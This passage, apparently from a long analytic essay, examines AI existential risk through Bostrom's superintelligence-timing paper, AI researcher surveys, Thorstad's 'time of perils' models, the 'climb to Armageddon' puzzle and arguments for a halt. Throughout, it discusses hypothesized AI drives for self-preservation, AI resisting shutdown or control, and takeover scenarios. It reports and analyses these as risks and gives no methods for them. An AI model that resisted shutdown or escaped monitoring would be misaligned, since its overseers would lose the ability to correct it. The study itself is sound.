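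The model also includes no outcome worse than death. One critic feared that powerful people with obedient AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If those lives were as long as the lives people would have if AI went well, and as bad as those lives would be good, each percentage point of servitude risk would lower the expected value as much as two points of extinction risk.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Kulveit objected that ordinary people want more than years of good life. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He thinks the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but answered that concern for children favors waiting while concern for elderly parents favors hurrying, and that AI might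 help people understand the world. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he had set aside.

That last reply is a large concession. As one of Barnett's critics argued, living people are the ones who have this wish, so even a person-affecting view can count it. The formula with F then applies even if future people have no moral weight of their own.

Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The table above supports Habryka, because even a weight of 1% changes the answer drastically.

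Kulveit also expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speeding up AI and to forget the assumptions. Bostrom called this plausible and said the same was true of much of his other work. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), which shared the abstract, shows how this might happen. The abstract opens with the surgery comparison and only then mentions a "person-affecting stance". A reader who doesn't know the term could easily miss that it leaves out all future generations.

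The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier about this in *Full speed ahead!*. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, and calls speeding up AI in the present circumstances abhorrent. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the interests of future generations for later, and thinks Bostrom can't escape that responsibility by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom defended the paper on the forum by saying that philosophers often work out what a single view implies, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers.

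Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom told Kulveit that working out the consequences of a choice is separate from saying who should make it. That answers the charge that the analysis assumes a planner will decide for everyone, but the calculation still omits people's actual attitude to the gamble.

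Häggström notes that in some of the paper's scenarios, an immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk. This is true only if safety work achieves nothing, or if life after the launch is so much better that slow safety progress isn't worth waiting for. In the model that counts only years of life, a 95% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of 15.5 years. Häggström worries more broadly that policymakers, or AI executives such as Amodei, will use the paper to justify racing. Its advice to reach AGI quickly would give them some support, but they would also have to accept its advice to pause before deployment.

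### Economists on wealth and extinction

Economists have studied a similar gamble in which the potential gain is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a society that can use AI to grow its economy faster but faces a constant chance of extinction each year it does so. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the society should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

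A simplified version of this problem shows why. Let g be the yearly growth that AI adds, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running AI a little longer is worthwhile while

g > δ × v

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If v is 6 today, AI adds 10% growth a year, and the yearly risk is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. The total risk after T years is 1 − e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk.

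| Value of extra consumption | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds as much as the last | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

The two societies face the same danger and the same growth and differ only in how much they value being rich, yet one accepts more than seven times as much risk as the other.

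Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth after an AI takeover. Their answer depends on whether the value of a year of life has an upper limit. If it does, the highest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth is

1 − value of a year now ÷ value of the best possible year

In the second row of the table, a year of life is worth 6 today. The first doubling of consumption adds a half, the next adds a quarter, and so on, so the value can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The first row has no such limit, so enough wealth could justify almost any risk.

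Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might choose not to develop the technology if the risk can't be eliminated. They find that this result can be reversed only if the value of consumption has no upper limit.

Bostrom's thresholds are higher mainly because the benefit he considers is a longer life. People who consume fifty times as much must still fit it into the same number of hours, whereas a longer life gives them more hours. Jones also finds that society should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. The "full cup" view puts a similar upper limit on the value of a longer life, which is why so much of Bostrom's case depends on rejecting it.

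Someone who accepts a gamble may still pay to improve the odds, just as a patient who has agreed to an operation would still pay for a better surgeon. Growiec and Prettner find that even a planner who sees no limit to the value of wealth would pay a large amount to reduce the risk.

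## What AI researchers say about alignment: important, hard, but worth working on now?

Spending money to reduce AI risk makes sense only if it would work, and AI researchers should be well placed to judge whether it would. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 people answered. News reports mostly covered their estimates of extinction risk, but *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also reports how important they think alignment is, how hard they think it is, and how valuable they think it is to work on today.

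These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in its methods *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but researchers still use the 2023 edition as a benchmark. In November 2026, for example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with those of the 2023 respondents.

### One problem, three ratings

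Respondents first read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook. Russell worries about machines that make very good decisions, whether or not they are conscious. A machine's decisions are good only by the standard its designers give it, and that standard may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He also expects any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

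Russell gives a mathematical reason why a small mismatch could matter. If a system can change n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. In the words of the summary, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, the objective of a system that runs a factory might depend on output and cost but not on how clean the river is. If dumping waste in the river saves a penny a ton, the system will dump all of it.

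| Question about Russell's problem | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it important? | Among the most important in the field 13%, very important 41%, moderately important 32%, not important 9%, not a real problem 5% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much harder 21%, harder 36%, as hard 30%, easier 10%, much easier 3% |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much more valuable 9%, more valuable 22%, as valuable 39%, less valuable 22%, much less valuable 8% |

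Of the AI researchers surveyed, 54% called alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder than other problems. They were almost evenly split on the value of working on it today, with 31% saying it was more valuable than working on other problems and 30% saying it was less.

Seven in ten still considered the work at least as valuable as work on other problems in AI, which include the ones they had chosen to work on themselves. But at least 23% of respondents (54% − 31%) gave the problem one of the top two ratings for importance without calling it more valuable to work on. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the same pattern for 2022 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article about the survey, although ratings of the problem's importance, difficulty and urgency had all risen since 2016.

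### Why an important problem might not be worth working on

The survey didn't ask for reasons, but one of several possible reasons is that respondents thought it was too early to work on alignment. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Someone who expects dangerous systems to be decades away may think that researchers will learn more once they can study them directly.

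If that was the main reason, it has become weaker. In the survey's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. He guided the work, and the survey's milestone required AI to succeed without human help, but the proof still came decades sooner than the forecast suggested.

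Another possible reason is that the problem was too hard. In a 1986 talk about research, the mathematician Richard Hamming said that it is "not the consequence that makes a problem important" but having a reasonable way to attack it. He didn't count time travel and antigravity as important problems, despite their enormous consequences, because nobody knew how to begin. Respondents may have thought alignment important in the everyday sense but not in Hamming's. However, if some of them already used the word his way, their first answer took tractability into account, and we need another explanation for their third.

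Respondents may also have thought alignment was someone else's job. A researcher who works on image recognition might leave it to safety specialists, or believe that enough people already work on it. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 similarly saw a high risk but wanted slightly fewer resources to go to preventing misaligned takeover.

Finally, respondents may have expected alignment work to do little good because they thought a disaster was unlikely, or because they expected ordinary engineering to prevent it, as LeCun does. Work on medical diagnosis, for example, might then seem a better use of a year.

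These reasons can lead to the same answer. Suppose one researcher thinks solving alignment would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, but that doubling the number of people working on it would solve only 0.01% of the problem. Another thinks a solution would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, but that doubling the number of people would solve 1% of the problem. Both conclude that the extra people would lower the risk by 0.001 points, and might tick "less valuable". But the first should change their mind if a promising new research method appears, and the second if there is evidence that AI systems resist being shut down.

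To tell the reasons apart, a follow-up survey would need to put questions like these to the same people:

| Follow-up question | Answer | Reason it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Would a year of work on this problem achieve more now or in ten years? | In ten years | Too early |
| How much more of the problem would twice as many researchers solve? | Almost none | Too hard |
| Would the same year of work achieve more if a safety specialist did it instead of you? | Much more | Someone else's job |
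| If someone solved the problem tomorrow, how much would the risk of catastrophe fall? | Hardly at all | Low expected return |

### Extinction in different words

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. Nearly all respondents also answered a question about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

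| Outcome | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" impact, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% | 38% |

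Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher answers, and the difference in the means is too large to be easily explained by chance. Mentioning a loss of control may have brought a particular story to mind. The medians make the effect look bigger than it was. The share of people who answered 10% or above was only four percentage points higher, but that was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

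Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. Respondents either expected most of the danger to come within a century or paid little attention to the deadline.

All three extinction questions have the same problem as the 2026 survey of safety leaders, in that they combine extinction and disempowerment with an "or". AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and has some evidence that the share is low. Reporting a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity therefore overstates what the respondents said.

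For the question about long-run impact, respondents instead had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 52% to the two good outcomes and 27% to the two bad ones. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of that group gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.

The mean of only 9% for an extremely bad impact is harder to explain. Respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should if anything have raised their estimates. Perhaps they gave less to the worst option because they had to divide 100% among five. Or perhaps some respondents don't think that disempowerment would be extremely bad, in which case the 9% reflects how bad they think it would be as well as how likely they think it is.

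Grace and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in answers about how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. For example, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents may have been concerned about a scenario because they thought it especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and the results don't show which.

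Respondents supported safety research much more strongly than any of the risk estimates might suggest. Seventy percent thought society should prioritize it more than it does now (34% said much more and 36% said more), up from 49% in 2016. Another 22% said about the same, and 8% said less or much less.

Although 70% wanted more safety research, only 31% thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other AI problems. These results are compatible, partly because AI Impacts defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. Its examples included making systems easier to interpret and studying policy, and someone who considers Russell's problem remote could want more of both. The two questions also made different comparisons, so a respondent might want society to move money into AI safety from outside AI without thinking that alignment deserves it more than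 other AI problems do.

The researchers supported more safety research but were divided on how fast AI should progress. When asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one.

### Whether the questions steer the answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from researchers AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying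 how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply. Other critics noted that some of the survey's funding came from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about AI risk.

Dietterich's objection about assumptions applies to the question on long-run impact but not to the three on extinction. Van Erven is right that the first extinction question gives no mechanism, but the second gives at least a vague one and produced higher estimates.

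Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In its FAQ, AI Impacts says that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone left in protest. Seniority made little difference. About 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those whose work had more than 10,000 citations.

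AI Impacts relies most on the reply that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but weaker evidence that the survey didn't steer respondents, since people who have never considered a subject may be the easiest to influence by raising it.

Answers can also depend a great deal on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a slightly adapted version of the first extinction question. The audience members had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and they answered more than two years later than the AI researchers.

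### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom he had found through a safety fellowship. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

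He found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and put more weight on safety research. The table's last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

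| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
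| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The professional groups differ only slightly over whether AI will develop drives to protect itself, but much more over whether people could then switch it off. The sample includes at most about ten safety researchers, though, so that group's averages are rough.

Field's results give some support to the "too early" explanation. At least 19% of respondents (77% + 42% − 100%) must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about.

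Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term, which refers to the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. A third knew equally little about the alignment problem. The respondents least familiar with these concepts were also the least concerned, and Field concludes that safety advocates should begin by explaining the basics.

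That advice assumes that learning the concepts makes people more worried, but already worried people may also be more likely to learn them. Recruiting safety researchers through a fellowship also strengthens the correlation between familiarity and concern, because these researchers have both. The same problem affects the 2023 survey, where respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues warn that concern may have led people to think about the subject.

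A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. Russell's point about self-preservation and resources describes instrumental convergence in plain words, and most of the 2023 respondents who read it thought the problem was very important.

### What researchers name without a prompt

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question to avoid leading them: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, while 4.0% were about alignment and control and 1.0% about disempowerment. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%.

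Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "Our survey suggests not". But an open question of this kind measures what comes to mind first, and a person can name only one top worry. Suppose every AI researcher thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI will flood the internet with lies. They might all name misinformation, and 0% would name extinction. The 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

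The difference can be large. Only 8.8% of the answers in the London survey named misinformation, whereas 86% of respondents in the 2023 survey said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys covered different groups of researchers, but the low figure in the London survey doesn't mean that those who didn't name misinformation don't care about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking AI researchers for a probability of extinction hides the diversity of their concerns. Answers to the team's open question do include worries that AI Impacts never listed, such as hype, and they show that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first. The answers are useful for learning what would interest researchers, but they don't show how likely researchers think extinction is or how much they think more research would help.

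The two teams also disagree about the London survey's response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which is consistent with counting only the 4,260 responses that O'Donovan's team analyzed. AI Impacts reports 15% for its own survey, but it counts anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison.

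Even the worries respondents raise unprompted depend partly on their forecasts. About half of the London respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

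## Arguments that a high risk does not make prevention worth more

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a higher risk of extinction often makes work on preventing it less valuable. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people matter as much as present ones. But a person who expects a high risk in every century should also expect humanity to have a short future, so there is less to save.

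### The same risk in every century

Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives is worth v. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

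At a risk of 1% a century, the future is worth as much as 99 centuries. At 20%, it is worth only four.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later risks. It lowers the chance of extinction this century by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century plus the expected value of all the later ones, v + v(1 − r)/r, which comes to v/r. So

value of the project = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

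The risk cancels out.

| | r = 1% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| What humanity gains by surviving this century, v/r | 100v | 5v |
| Risk removed by cutting this century's risk by a tenth | 0.1 points | 2 points |
| Value of that cut | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value of removing one full percentage point | 1v | 0.05v |

When the risk is twenty times as high, the project removes twenty times as much risk, but the future it protects is a twentieth as long. Similarly, curing one disease adds less to a patient's life if the patient will probably die of something else soon. In the last row, where the project removes a fixed amount of risk, the pessimist has a twentieth as much reason to support it.

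The value f × v can still be very large. If ten billion people live throughout the century, v is a trillion years of life, and cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 100 billion of those years. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than anything else. Cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth about one year of life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, he accepts that the benefit to people alive today may justify the cost of some prevention, and says his argument does little to challenge this.

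The result changes if later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a 20% risk and 10v at a 1% risk. Growth makes prevention more valuable at both levels of risk, but much more so at the lower one. Without this growth, even a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only about 0.56v at a 20% risk.

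Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who become more worried about extinction may become less patient, and therefore less willing to pay for prevention. People discount the future partly because they may not live to see it. Parents who care about their children have less reason to do so, since the children can benefit after the parents die, but the children would not survive extinction either. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, there is a 95% chance that someone will be alive to benefit from an investment that pays off in 50 years. At 2% a year, the chance is only 36%. Growiec and Prettner think this impatience helps explain why humanity spends so little on prevention, though they add that many people dismiss a risk that has never come true.

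### If the dangerous period ends

A 20% risk in this century shrinks the future only if the risk stays high in later centuries, and many people who worry about AI think the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this view the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought some civilizations learn to manage their dangerous technologies and others destroy themselves.

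Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level. Let S be the expected value of the future from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds f × v. The second part, which can be enormous, is the risk removed (f × r) times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries times the value of the safe future. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

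| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The same cut was worth 0.1v under a constant risk. Its value is very large only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

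A short dangerous period also supports the usual view that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. If the danger lasts one century, the large part of the formula is f × r × S, which rises in proportion to r. If it lasts five centuries, the value of prevention rises until r reaches 20% a century and then falls, because humanity becomes unlikely to survive the other four centuries.

Thorstad answers that nobody has given a good reason to expect such a steep fall. Future technology will probably be more powerful than ours, which suggests that the risk will rise. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. But several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make prevention at most twenty times as important to their governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the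 worst risks come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. Others hope that settling space will protect us. This would help against natural disasters, but Ord puts their total risk this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risks. An AI that had taken over the Earth could probably also defeat a colony on Mars.

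He leaves out the argument that matters most for AI, which is that AI itself could end the danger, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He says this raises too many questions for one paper. His challenge therefore does not fully answer people who expect a well-aligned superintelligence to make later centuries safe. But they have to defend that prediction as well as their estimate of the risk, and the single authority might become the kind of permanent dictatorship that others fear.

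Uncertainty about future risk also strengthens the case for prevention. According to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that humanity ever gets the risk close to zero. Suppose someone sees a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century and a 1% chance that after two centuries it will fall to one in 100,000 per century. If the risk does fall, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1,600v. Multiplied by the 1% chance, that is 16v, or 160 times what the same cut is worth under constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either way about whether humanity will last a billion years.

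Some people distrust any argument in which a small chance of a huge gain outweighs everything else. Thorstad mentions this worry about claims that humanity's survival has infinite value. The worry is less convincing when the chance is 1%, since people insure their houses against much less likely events.

### If safety work only delays failure

In Thorstad's model, prevention always does some good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that it may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling. A fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

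Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

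It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures, because they leave the probability of failure at 100% and make the failure worse. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion, and they ask readers which premise they would give up. The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

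Cappelen and colleagues doubt an optimist's objection to the first premise, that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety takes great precision, while a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. Even if safety usually stays ahead of the danger, one brief lapse is enough to cause a disaster, and a later lapse does more harm.

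Another reply challenges the second premise by proposing that we limit the damage a failing AI can do, as a net would limit the harm to the climber if she fell. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can bring back the dead, and that such measures may also postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. But they accept that a measure could be worthwhile if it both prevents failures and limits their damage, like handles fixed to the rock that the climber can grab as she falls.

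A third group objects that the first failure isn't the only thing that matters. People might learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one, or AI might do enough good beforehand to outweigh the harm. Worse disasters might also be coming anyway. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. They say we should obviously save the village, even though the first successful attack would then be larger, but they argue that AI is different because the final disaster isn't certain. A superintelligence might ignore us, as we mostly ignore ants, and an early accident might make a later one less likely.

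That answer reveals how much the argument depends on what happens after an accident. Suppose an early accident would kill a million people. If AI development then continued without effective safety work, a later accident would kill a billion. Let s be the chance that the early accident stops AI development. Let q be the chance that safety work good enough to prevent the early accident also prevents the later one. The expected deaths are

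without the safety work: 1 million + (1 − s) × 1 billion

with the safety work: (1 − q) × 1 billion

The safety work saves lives on average if q + 0.1% is greater than s. The result therefore depends mostly on whether safety work is more likely to prevent the large disaster than a small disaster is to stop AI. If failure is certain, q is zero, and even a 1% chance that an accident would stop AI makes the safety work harmful on average. Someone who sets q at 20% would reach the same conclusion only if they thought the chance that an accident would stop AI was above 20.1%.

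In a forum discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that the climber is a poor match for Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposals, because the main safety measure people now argue for is halting AI development. A halt is more like persuading the climber to come down. It doesn't make AI more powerful before it fails, so the third premise is false for a halt. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a policy their argument might support.

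### Near-certain doom that people can prevent

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies* quotes its central claim. If anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This is a conditional claim, and it leaves open whether anyone will build one. Leaving aside other ways for AI to cause extinction,

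overall risk = chance that someone builds it × chance that everyone dies if they do

Two people can agree on everything in this formula and still disagree about what to do. In this made-up example, both think there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will be too hard to build.

| | Thinks a halt is possible | Thinks a halt is politically impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if someone builds it | 95% | 95% |
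| Chance that someone builds it, with no campaign for a treaty | 90% | 90% |
| Overall risk with no campaign | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance that someone builds it, with a campaign | 60% | 90% |
| Overall risk with a campaign | 57% | 85.5% |
| Risk removed by the campaign | 28.5 points | None |

Both people would give the same p(doom) today. The first person can call doom both very likely and preventable, because the two words describe outcomes under different policies. The second person should not give any money to the campaign.

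Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the first person. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the real uncertainty is whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger. If leaders do, Yudkowsky and Soares think stopping is not unrealistic. They expect some countries might go ahead anyway, so a treaty would need monitoring and enforcement. They see some precedent for this in the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a proposed treaty to pause AI development short of superintelligence, and gives the book as one of its main motivations.

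A halt is worth more if superintelligence, once built, is very likely to cause extinction. If that risk is 95%, lowering the chance that someone builds superintelligence by one percentage point lowers the risk of extinction by 0.95 points. If it is 5%, the reduction is only 0.05 points, and the benefits lost through a halt might outweigh it. The 95% estimate gives much less support to technical safety work. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk so high because they concluded that nobody really knows how to align such a system.

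Someone who thinks a halt is impossible can only try to raise the 5% chance that people survive a superintelligence. Alignment research might still be worth doing if it could raise that chance to 6%. Otherwise this person has little reason to work on preventing extinction from AI, despite fearing it as much as Yudkowsky does. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible and doubts that people will listen to him, but he still asks them to stop building one.

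Both people already agree about alignment, so to settle this disagreement they need evidence about governments, such as how well earlier treaties worked and what leaders now believe about AI. Pessimism about a halt can be partly self-fulfilling, because a government that expects others to break a treaty has less reason to sign one.

Other critics dispute the 95%. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven and lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first two bear directly on the conditional risk. The third matters because researchers could develop better techniques by then, which could make the condition out of date.

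### Each route to survival calls for different work

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein describe four ways humanity might survive and argue that each calls for its own kind of work.

| Route to survival | Main obstacle | Work it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build | AI keeps improving, with a lot of money and talent behind it | Reducing smaller harms, such as misinformation |
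| Humanity bans it | Countries and companies are in a race, and many don't accept the danger | Using accidents to win support for a ban |
| Powerful AI has no wish to destroy us | AI may compete with people for resources and resist their control | Alignment research, and treating AI systems well enough that they will cooperate |
| People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Small chances of failure add up over thousands of years | Tools for monitoring AI and shutting it down |

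Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. If each route has a 50% chance of success after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years.

Raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.9³, or 0.73 points, on the pessimist's estimate, but by only 0.5³, or 0.125 points, on the other person's. The first reduction is larger because the pessimist thinks the other three routes will probably all fail. That favors spending more when the risk is high, unless the pessimist also thinks that raising the chance of alignment by a point would take about six times as much work.

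Work on one route can also undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a system that can get past the technology destroys humanity. Someone who mainly hopes for a ban might therefore prefer rules that make companies pay for accidents over licensing rules that prevent them, while someone who relies on monitoring would prefer the licensing rules.

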